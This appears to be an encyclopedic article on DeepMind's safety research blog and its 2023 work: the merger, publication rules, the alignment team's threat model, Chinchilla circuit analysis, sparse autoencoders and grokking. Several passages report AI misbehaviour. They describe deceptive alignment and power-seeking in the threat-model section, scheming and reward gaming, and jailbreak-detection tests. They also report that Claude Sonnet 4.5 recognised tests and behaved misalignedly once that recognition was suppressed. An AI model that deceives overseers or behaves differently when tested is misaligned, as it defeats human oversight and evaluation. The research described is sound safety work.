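# The DeepMind Safety Research blog in 2023, the year of the Google DeepMind merger

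## The blog, the merger and where the team published

DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, started in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In September 2018 its safety researchers opened a blog called DeepMind Safety Research on Medium, a general blogging site. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the first post, which sorted technical AI safety into three areas. Specification means making a system's objective match what its designers really want. Robustness means keeping the system within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks it. Assurance means being able to monitor and control the system while it runs. Ortega and Maini expected their views to change, but they thought these areas would cover most future research and planned for later posts to fit within them.

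On 20 April 2023 DeepMind merged with Google Brain, until then part of Google Research. Google DeepMind (2023) published the message in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the two groups would form a single unit called Google DeepMind, which he would lead. Hassabis gave mostly practical reasons: the work needed more speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. In a note Google published the same day, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that pooling the talent and backing it with Google's computing power would speed up progress. Jeff Dean became chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind. His first big project was a series of models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, which Google later released as Gemini. The rest of Google Research, including its work on responsible AI, stayed outside the new unit.

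Hassabis and Pichai both promised to build general AI safely and responsibly. Neither mentioned DeepMind's alignment teams, which work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, or announced any change in what researchers could publish. In Bloomberg, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis ran the unit until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

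### The safety teams

In March 2023, a month before the merger, DeepMind had teams called Scalable Alignment, Alignment, and Strategy and Governance. The two alignment teams differed mainly in method. Scalable Alignment worked mostly with large language models and was building towards debate, a technique in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. The Alignment team tried a wider range of ideas and first tested them by conceptual argument about whether they could plausibly still work on far more capable systems. Conceptual argument was much faster than running experiments but gave less useful feedback.

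By August 2024 Google DeepMind had a single AGI Safety and Alignment team. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described the team as the company's main one for technical work on existential risk from AI. It had two parts. AGI Alignment worked on interpretability and on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for dealing with such capabilities when they appear. The team was part of a larger organisation led by Anca Dragan, which also included a group that did safety training for the then-current Gemini models.

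Shah and colleagues reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in 2024 up to that August, which made it about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023. When a reader asked for the headcount, a team member answered that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on whom one counted, and that the growth figures were based on one somewhat arbitrary way of counting. The safety group therefore grew quickly after the merger, but it is unclear whether the merger was the cause. The 2023 figure includes nearly four months before the merger, and Shah and colleagues did not credit the merger with any of the growth.

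### Four pieces from 2023

Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah posted an outline of the alignment team's plan on 7 March 2023, about six weeks before the merger. It appeared on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for alignment research whose posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger discussion site. Three research papers followed that year. The first traced how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. The second, in September, offered a theory of grokking, in which a network's test accuracy jumps from poor to good long after the network has fitted its training data. The third, in December, criticised methods that try to find out what a language model knows without using labelled examples.

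| Date in 2023 | Piece | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | The alignment team's plan | Alignment Forum |
| July | Circuit analysis of Chinchilla | Preprint and Alignment Forum |
| September | Theory of grokking | Preprint and Alignment Forum |
| December | Critique of unsupervised knowledge discovery | Preprint and Alignment Forum |

It remains unclear whether the Medium blog also carried any of the four.

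The team was already posting on the forums before the merger. Krakovna, whose user name is Vika, kept a running collection of the team's posts there. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) lists a dozen of them from between May 2022 and March 2023, the last of which is the plan. They include a review of the literature on how AI might cause a catastrophe, the team's opinions on arguments that AGI would end in ruin, and a job advertisement.

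### Activations, logits and circuits

All three papers are about the internal workings of neural networks, and they share some vocabulary. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. It first turns its input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers. Each layer then multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to them (a common one replaces every negative number with zero) and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations, and these differ from one input to the next. Anyone with full access to a model can record its activations, or overwrite some of them during a computation to see what happens.

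A language model finishes by giving a score to every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, that could come next. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so one more step is necessary to get probabilities. If z_i is the logit of option i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a model has only three options, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives A about 67%, B 24% and C 9%. Adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing, because only the differences between them count. Doubling all three does make a difference: A rises to about 87%, although the order of the options is the same as before. A network can thus become more confident simply by making its logits larger, and the theory of grokking makes use of this.

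A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. In one simple circuit that researchers have found in language models, one component records which word came before each word in the text. A second component uses this to find what followed the current word the last time it appeared, and raises that word's logit. If "Chinchilla" came after "called" earlier in a passage, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Chinchilla" after the next "called". Researchers test a proposed circuit by overwriting a component's activations and checking whether the logits change as their explanation predicts. Finding that the component is active at the right moment is not enough, because the rest of the network might not use its output. Explaining what a network does by working out its internal computations is called mechanistic interpretability.

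### Publication rules

Google had begun to hold back research before the merger. In February 2023 Jeff Dean told staff to stop sharing their work outside Google for the time being, according to the Washington Post report behind Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Until then Dean had run the department rather like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. The arrival of ChatGPT three months earlier prompted the change. Dean's instruction was to his own staff at Google, and DeepMind was still a separate laboratory.

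The evidence about DeepMind itself comes from spring 2025, when the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relayed the scientists' explanation that the company wanted to protect its competitive edge. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, citing the same report, added that management sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely, for instance when they contained sensitive information about Gemini.

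Competition with OpenAI most likely led to both the merger and the restrictions on publishing. People gave it as the reason for both sets of restrictions, and Bloomberg's reporters explained the merger the same way. The merger may well have made it easier for Google's commercial priorities to reach DeepMind's papers, but the dates weaken the case that it caused the restrictions. Dean's instruction came two months before the two groups joined, and the accounts of stricter vetting at DeepMind came almost two years after. The competitive pressure has not eased since. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory's tighter focus on Gemini had displaced the open-ended science that once drew academics to DeepMind.

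It is harder to say how much any of this affected safety research. The Chinchilla, grokking and knowledge-discovery papers all came out after the merger, and two of them used Chinchilla, DeepMind's own model. This shows that such work could still be published in 2023, though Chinchilla was by then more than a year old and much less sensitive than Gemini. Some safety work stays inside the company for a more mundane reason. In the discussion under the August 2024 summary, a team member explained that most of the practical safety work on Google's models is applying known techniques, which does not lend itself to papers.

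More recently, Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legal restrictions on what they may say. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the contracts contain clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google says it does not apply them to former employees and has already changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want the old agreements changed too. These clauses are separate from the review of papers, but a safety researcher who wanted to write critically about the company would have to deal with both.

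### Medium, the forums and Substack

The clearest account of how the team divided its writing between outlets comes from a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's blog for its alignment researchers, which opened on 1 December 2025. The first post, *Hello World*, presented the blog as a place for work that would otherwise go unpublished, including sketches and ideas that the researchers were still exploring. In the discussion, someone who had worked on one of Google DeepMind's safety papers suggested that the company might do the same, if its researchers had the time and its internal publication restrictions allowed it. The commenter thought the Medium blog did not serve this purpose, because it was aimed much more at laypeople and mostly announced finished papers.

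A member of the DeepMind team disagreed, saying that the team already posted most of its informal work directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They said the Medium blog was for safety researchers who had only a little time and wouldn't read a full paper, not for laypeople. As evidence, they cited a post about scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The post explained the idea in one sentence before turning to the research, an approach they said would never work for a general audience.

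The team member also doubted that a company blog does much for readers, and thought its main effect was to attach the company's name to a piece. That helps the company's reputation and draws more attention to the piece, whether or not it deserves it. For rough, informal research, this seemed more of a drawback than a benefit. The first commenter accepted this and withdrew the suggestion.

The disagreement about audience was smaller than it looked. The commenter's impression came almost entirely from one paper, about MONA, a training method meant to stop AI systems from learning multi-step ways to game their reward. The team had written it up for both Medium and LessWrong, and the commenter remembered hearing that the Medium version would assume less knowledge of the field. That was roughly right, but the Medium version was still meant for machine-learning researchers with some interest in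 safety, while the LessWrong version was for people deeply involved in AGI safety. This suggests that the Medium blog was a digest for professionals. However, the exchange took place well after 2023, so it doesn't prove that the team divided its work the same way that year.

By July 2026 the team had a new outlet, a Substack newsletter. Shah and Farquhar (2026) used it to publish *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the team's first major update in nearly two years, which the team also posted on the Alignment Forum. They wrote that Frontier Safety had spread far beyond the team to many groups across Google. The team was now putting more effort into getting safety techniques into Google's products, after years of avoiding whatever was a current priority for Gemini. It made this change because it thought current models were probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research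 for progress on one to carry over to the other. The team had not yet published its recent experiments on debate or most of its work on developing safeguards against severe risks.

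## March to July 2023: the alignment team's plan and circuit analysis of Chinchilla

The plan that Krakovna and Shah posted in March 2023 came from the slides of a talk at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. They first called it the alignment team's strategy, but changed the title when some readers took the slides for everything the team had thought about the subject. In a disclaimer, they wrote that the plan gave the team's own views, that DeepMind had not officially endorsed it, and that they did not intend it to be detailed or complete.

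### The threat model

Krakovna and Shah expected AGI to come from scaling up foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) and fine-tuning them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and further training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. Krakovna and Shah thought only a few more fundamental innovations would probably be needed. They also thought such systems would plausibly be goal-directed, meaning they would pursue a goal coherently in new situations. The systems might also have situational awareness, such as information that they are computer programs being trained by people.

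Two technical faults could give a system like this the wrong goal. Specification gaming comes from bad training feedback, which rewards outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would not have chosen. For example, if raters approve of confident summaries whose errors they can't spot, the model learns to be convincing rather than accurate. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the feedback is good. The system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that always found the exit at the right-hand end of its training mazes may run skilfully to the right-hand end of a new maze even though there is no exit there.

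If an existential catastrophe happened, the team thought it would most likely begin with a mix of the two faults, with goal misgeneralisation contributing slightly more. The resulting system plans towards a goal nobody wanted and seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. Krakovna and Shah expected such a system to arise mainly during RLHF, which tends to make models more goal-directed. Developers then fail to detect the problem, partly because the system hides its aims (deceptive alignment) and partly because interpretability is hard. Finally, society responds too weakly to earlier warning signs, and decision-makers don't understand in time what is happening. Krakovna and Shah were unsure how likely this scenario was in absolute terms.

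The deception step was already in dispute. In the discussion of the team's earlier review of threat models, a critic argued that this step was unnecessary because RLHF directly rewards outputs that mislead raters, so a model could pick up deceptive habits without ever planning to deceive anyone. One of the review's authors put the odds at perhaps 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception. The disagreement matters because the plan depends on the hope that in the worst cases the AI "knows" it is doing something its designers don't want. If a system computes that deceiving people would be useful, researchers have something to look for. The critic doubted that a habit of deceiving would be visible in the same way.

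### Components, enablers and the model that has to win only once

Krakovna and Shah pictured training as a path through a space of possible models. By default, the path ends among highly competent, misaligned models. They wanted to find a key point on it, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and redirect training from there. They divided the work into components and enablers. Components are techniques for building an aligned model, such as debate and process-based feedback, which rates a model's reasoning steps as well as its results. Enablers help researchers detect models with dangerous properties. They include mechanistic interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to predict sudden changes in ability such as grokking. One reader who liked the plan pointed out that some entries, like "mitigating goal misgeneralization", were closer to problem statements than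 to research proposals.

The plan's components were close to OpenAI's, since both companies were working on better human supervision built on RLHF. But DeepMind's team was less confident that the components would work by default, so it relied more on enablers. OpenAI also made AI tools for alignment research a major part of its plan, while DeepMind's team mostly counted on other people to build them.

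The plan listed as one reason for hope that the game is "skewed in our favour", because developers can restart training, choose exactly what data the model sees, and use interpretability to examine and change its beliefs and goals. A commenter objected that the model has to win only once. Shah replied that this changed the balance somewhat, but not very much, because developers also have to win only once, by building a single aligned system powerful enough to end the period of danger. He didn't expect either kind of win while humans were still doing a meaningful share of alignment work. Instead, he expected many AI systems that could take over together but not individually.

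Shah answers the objection logically, but his reply is less reassuring in practice. If no single system determines the outcome, developers have to keep catching misaligned models for as long as the danger lasts. The advantages on the list also depend on detecting misalignment, since developers would have no reason to restart a training run that looked fine. In March 2023 nobody could reliably read the beliefs and goals of a large language model, let alone edit them. Most detailed work on circuits had used far smaller networks.

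### The Chinchilla study

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) tested whether existing circuit analysis methods would work on Chinchilla. The model was about 600 times larger than the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in which a well-known earlier study had traced a circuit. Vladimir Mikulik, who led mechanistic interpretability in the alignment team, had proposed the project.

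The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to accounting. A model has to work out which option is right and then give its letter, and the study covered only the second step. Smaller models fail at this step. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answer. The full model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. Lieberum and colleagues thought the smaller models struggled because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than because the task is inherently difficult.

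One of their example questions asks when Marx thought religion would disappear. The correct answer, option C, is when a socialist revolution removed the need for capitalist ideology. The prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text, while an MLP processes each position separately. The researchers wanted to know which of these 5,200 components caused the model to predict C.

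They started with logit attribution. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the model turns the final total into logits. If the overall scaling is held fixed, each logit is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each component. Let d_A, d_B, d_C and d_D be what one component adds to the four letters' logits. Its net direct effect on the right answer is

d_C − (d_A + d_B + d_C + d_D) / 4

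When C is the correct answer, a head that adds 2 to C and 0.4 to each of the other three letters has a net effect of 1.2, which is 2 minus its average of 0.8 across all four letters. A head that adds 2 to all four has a net effect of zero. Averaged over 128 prompts from six topics that Chinchilla was good at, 45 "output nodes" (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

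Attention visualisation shows which positions a head draws its information from. On the Marx question, what the study calls a "correct letter" head draws mainly on the C label. Some other heads draw on all four labels about equally, some mostly on one fixed letter whatever the answer, and others on the last few tokens of the prompt. Surprisingly, the heads use the labels rather than the text of the options. Information in Chinchilla flows only forwards, so at the C label the model has not yet processed the text of option C. It seems that other components identify the right option and the correct letter heads then retrieve its letter.

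Activation patching is the usual way to test a proposed circuit by overwriting activations. The researchers would save a component's activation on the Marx question, whose answer is C, then run the model on a question whose answer is, say, A, and replace the same component's activation with the saved one. If the component matters, C should become more likely relative to the other letters. Patching all 45 output nodes at once recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen topics.

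Patching one component at a time gave messier results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects once later layers had responded. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this, or for why almost every component seemed harmful on questions where B was the right answer. One head with a small direct effect but a large total effect carried information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it.

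### Three dimensions and changed labels

The researchers then tried to find out what information the correct letter heads use. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position. It draws most on the positions whose keys best match the query, as measured by their dot product q·k. Splitting each query and key into its average (q_μ, k_μ) and its deviation from that average (q_δ, k_δ) gives four terms:

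q·k = q_μ·k_μ + q_δ·k_μ + q_μ·k_δ + q_δ·k_δ

Only the last term contained significant information about which answer was right. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these deviations to three dimensions, which kept roughly 65–80% of their variance, and the heads worked just as well on the normal questions. The keys for A, B, C and D formed a tetrahedron. Four points need at least three dimensions to be equally far apart, so the heads appear to use little more than they need to tell four options apart.

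This suggested that the keys mark the first, second, third and fourth items in a list, and the query picks one. If that explanation were complete, the names of the labels shouldn't matter.

| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the study's measure of performance |
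| Numbers as labels | Chinchilla itself did the task poorly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing |

With new labels, the keys and queries still pointed in roughly the same directions, but the signal was weaker. The heads therefore seem to combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers wrote short pseudocode for what the heads do and warned that it was only a first approximation. They expected the details it left out to matter for odd inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

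The study gives good evidence that the methods run at this scale. Neel Nanda, a co-author, wrote that nothing fundamentally broke, although the infrastructure was painful and finding the circuit took many months of manual work. He guessed that circuits are messy at every size, and became slightly more optimistic about doing this research on small models, where experiments are much faster. The evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism is weaker. Their explanation covers only the last part of one circuit, on one kind of question, and it partly fails when the labels change. It doesn't cover how Chinchilla works out the right answer, which is closer to what a detector of misaligned reasoning would have to reveal.

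Later studies answered some of the open questions. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examined three families of open models on several tasks. When the labels were unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, some models first gave high scores to A, B, C and D and switched to the right labels only in late layers. This fits the idea that part of the mechanism is tied to the usual letters. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) found that two smaller models select an option soon after processing the last one and attach a letter to it later. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in place, the early signal followed the option and the late signal followed the letter. This supports the account from Chinchilla, in which heads fetch the letter for an option the model has already selected.

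### Sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team next worked on reducing the compute needed to find circuits. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Shah and colleagues described AtP*, an improved approximation that estimates the importance of all components at once from two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. But this only helps to locate the important components, and the hardest part of the Chinchilla study had been working out what their activations meant.

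By 2024 the team was concentrating on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for that purpose. A single activation is hard to interpret because networks seem to store many more concepts than they have dimensions, an effect called superposition. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature means. The team designed two new kinds of SAE and released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs covering every layer of two of Google's open models.

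Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave mostly disappointing results on practical tasks. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Lieberum and several others who had worked on the Chinchilla study, reported a test of SAEs for detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and tested them on others. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. One using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. SAEs did help the team find misleading patterns in its own dataset, though Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that kind of task with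 simpler methods.

A reader on LessWrong objected that the experiment had really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that its failure was not specific to SAEs. That is a fair point about one experiment, but Smith and colleagues had put more weight on results from several groups, in which SAEs rarely beat simpler methods. They cut back their basic research on SAEs but did not abandon them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs more directly, on artificial data whose true features were known. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

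### Pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025 the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a concrete problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on a proxy task, and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations linked to this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

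The team's reasons for the change included a problem the Chinchilla researchers had already faced. When someone disables or overwrites one component, others may compensate, so the experiment misrepresents what the component normally does. The team did not rule out that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, but it thought an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed with the new direction. One argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned theirs around a practical result within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

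The interpretability team's later work looks quite different from the Chinchilla study. Shah and Farquhar reported in July 2026 that the team had helped put probes into Google's production systems to catch misuse. The team also investigates suspicious model behaviour to find out whether the model had bad intentions. In one case, what looked like self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions. Both kinds of work are still enablers in the 2023 plan's sense, but neither requires a full account of the circuit involved.

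### Scale or architecture

It is still unclear whether circuits become harder to find as models grow. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons to expect difficulty at 70 billion parameters and above: there are many more possible combinations of components, superposition may be worse, and each output may depend on more heads. All three are plausible, but the second and third are largely conjecture. There is little evidence from large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most circuit studies still use small models, and cites the Chinchilla work as a limited demonstration on a larger one.

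Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than size. In standard attention every head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, which most leading models now use, several heads share them. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one, and counted how many heads had to be disabled to do 80% damage to a task. Two models of similar size gave these counts:

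| Task | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which of two people received something | 2 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 |
| Recalling a fact | 50 | 1 |

The differences on the last two tasks are large, but they don't show that the bigger grouped-query models are easy to understand. Disabling one shared set of keys and values affects several heads at once, which may account for some of the gap. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer. That layer may do something many tasks need, in which case breaking it reveals little about how the model recalls a fact. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, a tenth of Chinchilla's size. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and methods, and that isolating the effect of architecture would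 require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

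## September 2023: why networks generalise late

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking in 2021, when they kept training small networks for about ten times longer than it took to fit the data. Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP that alignment researchers cared about it for two reasons. First, a network seemed to behave normally and then suddenly understand something and generalise very differently. Second, grokking was one of the most confusing results in deep learning, and explaining it might show what kinds of solution training tends to find. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed an explanation and used it to predict two new effects.

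### A late jump in accuracy

Their main task was addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. There are 113², or 12,769, possible questions. Varma and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a random selection of them and kept the rest for testing. Every training step used the whole training set, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0. Weight decay penalises large weights, pulling all the weights slightly towards zero at each step.

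In one randomly picked run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, but the test loss (a measure of error) had risen. The test loss started to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. In a run on the same task in *ExPLAIND* (2025), the network got nearly all the training questions right at about step 800, but almost none of the test questions. Its test accuracy was 100% by step 1,939.

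This is puzzling because training adjusts the weights only to do better on the training questions, and the network already answers all of those correctly. Part of the explanation is that the loss can keep falling after every answer is right. The loss on a question is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The network can still reduce this loss by making its logits larger, so the weights keep changing. But that could just make the network more confident in its memorised answers, which wouldn't help on the test.

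### Two circuits with different costs

Varma and colleagues suggest that the network contains two kinds of circuit that both fit the training data. A memorising circuit stores the answers one by one. A generalising circuit does the arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how: the network treats numbers as rotations around a circle and gives each possible answer c the logit

Σ_k cos(ω_k(a + b − c)), with ω_k = 2πk/113

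where the sum runs over a few values of k. For the right answer every cosine equals 1, and for a wrong one at least some are usually much smaller. This works for any a and b, including pairs the network has never seen.

Training with weight decay minimises

L = L_fit + (α/2)P²

where L_fit is the average of −log p over the training questions, α is the strength of the weight decay, and P is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Larger logits reduce the first term but usually need larger weights, which increase the second. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. To compare two circuits, Varma and colleagues scale them to give the same average logit and call the one with the smaller norm P_i more efficient.

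They then ask how training would divide the work between circuits. Let w_i be the factor by which training scales circuit i up or down. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so they assume that the scaled circuit has a norm of w_i^(1/κ) P_i. The quantity to minimise becomes

L_fit(Σ w_i C_i) + (α/2) Σ (w_i^(1/κ) P_i)²

where C_i stands for the logits from circuit i. If all the circuits give the same logits on the training data, only the total of the w_i affects the first term, and the second term decides how to split that total. For κ below 2, the best split is

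w_i ∝ P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ))

so every circuit gets some weight, but efficient ones get more. For κ of 2 or above, the most efficient circuit gets everything.

The generalising circuit's greater efficiency explains why training ends up favouring it, but the delay occurs only if that circuit also develops more slowly. The network memorises first, and as the generalising circuit grows, training can reduce the loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one. In a simulation with two fixed lookup tables as the circuits, Varma and colleagues produced grokking when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it less efficient, test loss stayed high throughout. When both circuits were learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss.

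They had therefore built slow learning into the simulation and didn't explain why it happens in real networks. Varma's best guess in the interview was that a generalising circuit has several parts that are useful only together, whereas a network can memorise each answer separately.

### The critical dataset size

The theory also has to explain why the generalising circuit should be more efficient. Suppose someone adds one question to the training set. A generalising circuit already answers it correctly and doesn't have to change, so it is as efficient with 5,000 questions as with 2,000. A memorising circuit will almost certainly get the new question wrong and needs extra weight to store the answer. It can't become more efficient in the process, because a more efficient circuit that fits the larger set would also have fitted the smaller one, and training would already have favoured it.

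With only a handful of questions, memorising should be cheaper than learning arithmetic. As the dataset grows, the norm of the memorising circuit rises while that of the generalising circuit stays the same, so at some point the two are equal. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size, D_crit:

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

An illustrative example uses κ = 1.2, the value in the paper's simulation, which makes the best split w_i ∝ P_i^(−3). It assumes a norm of 1 for the generalising circuit and √(D/500) for the memorising circuit, where D is the number of training questions. The square root and the 500 are invented.

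| Training questions | Memorising norm | Generalising norm | Memorising : generalising weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 : 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 : 8 |

The critical size here is 500 questions. With 2,000 questions and a total weight of 9, the best split is 8 for the generalising circuit and 1 for the memorising one, which gives a squared norm of 8^(5/3) + 4 = 36. The squared norm would be about 39 with the generalising circuit alone and about 156 with the memorising circuit alone. On a test question the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer, but the generalising circuit easily outweighs it. With 125 questions, the memorising circuit would outweigh the generalising one and the network would answer wrongly. The split doesn't depend on α, the strength of the weight decay, so changing α should not move the critical size.

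The formula is a simplification. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author said that the team had expected real circuits to follow this kind of power law, but that nearly all its evidence was against this. Varma told Filan that it was "completely unrealistic" to treat the circuits as independent, since in real networks they share many weights. The argument for a critical size doesn't depend on the power law. It requires only that the parameter norm needed to memorise grows with the dataset until it exceeds the norm needed to generalise, which stays constant.

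### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues first predicted that memorising would become less efficient on larger datasets and that generalising would not. They trained networks on random answers so that they could only memorise. To get networks that only generalised, they used large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the circular arithmetic. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, but the generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

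The next two predictions were about what they called ungrokking. If a network that has already generalised continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, so test accuracy should collapse. The collapse should be sharp as the dataset shrinks and should not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They trained networks on the full dataset and then on subsets of various sizes. Test accuracy dropped from near 100% to near zero over a narrow range of sizes, while training accuracy stayed perfect, and the curves for different weight decays almost coincided. They also found ungrokking on many of nine further tasks, and in most of those cases weight decay again made little difference.

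The fourth prediction, semi-grokking, was weaker because the theory allows two outcomes near the critical size. The network might settle on one circuit, or it might keep a balanced mixture and rise late to only partial accuracy. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and at least six ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at a middling level before generalising fully, and one of these stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through the data. The researchers guessed that many of the semi-grokking runs would have reached full accuracy with more training.

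Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory. Networks often forget old tasks when they train on new data, but here the researchers only removed data. Other explanations of grokking don't easily account for this result. One is that the network takes a long time to find a good internal representation of the numbers, but a network that has generalised already has one. Another is that training wanders at random until it reaches a general solution, but this doesn't explain why it would leave that solution only when the dataset is small.

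The critical size (D_crit) depends on a network's starting point, which it wouldn't if efficiency alone determined the outcome. Networks reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 questions when they started from scratch, but with only 800–1,000 when they had generalised first. Varma and colleagues concluded that D_crit was an oversimplified concept, and their theory gives no way to calculate it in advance.

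### Grokking without weight decay

The researchers said the biggest problem for the theory is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They suggested that ordinary training already favours efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why grokking gets slower as weight decay falls but doesn't always disappear.

Recent measurements fit that pattern fairly well. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learning addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to generalise on addition at a weight decay of 1.0, 28,000 at 0.3 and 98,000 at 0.1, and never did so without weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) used a much smaller network and found grokking in 20% of runs with no weight decay, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0, where the penalty was so strong that the network barely learned.

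Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors are one reason grokking so often fails without weight decay. Computers usually store the numbers in these calculations to about seven significant digits, so adding anything much below 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the correct logit is far enough above the rest, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. Training on that question then no longer raises the correct logit, and when this happens on enough questions, the network stops improving.

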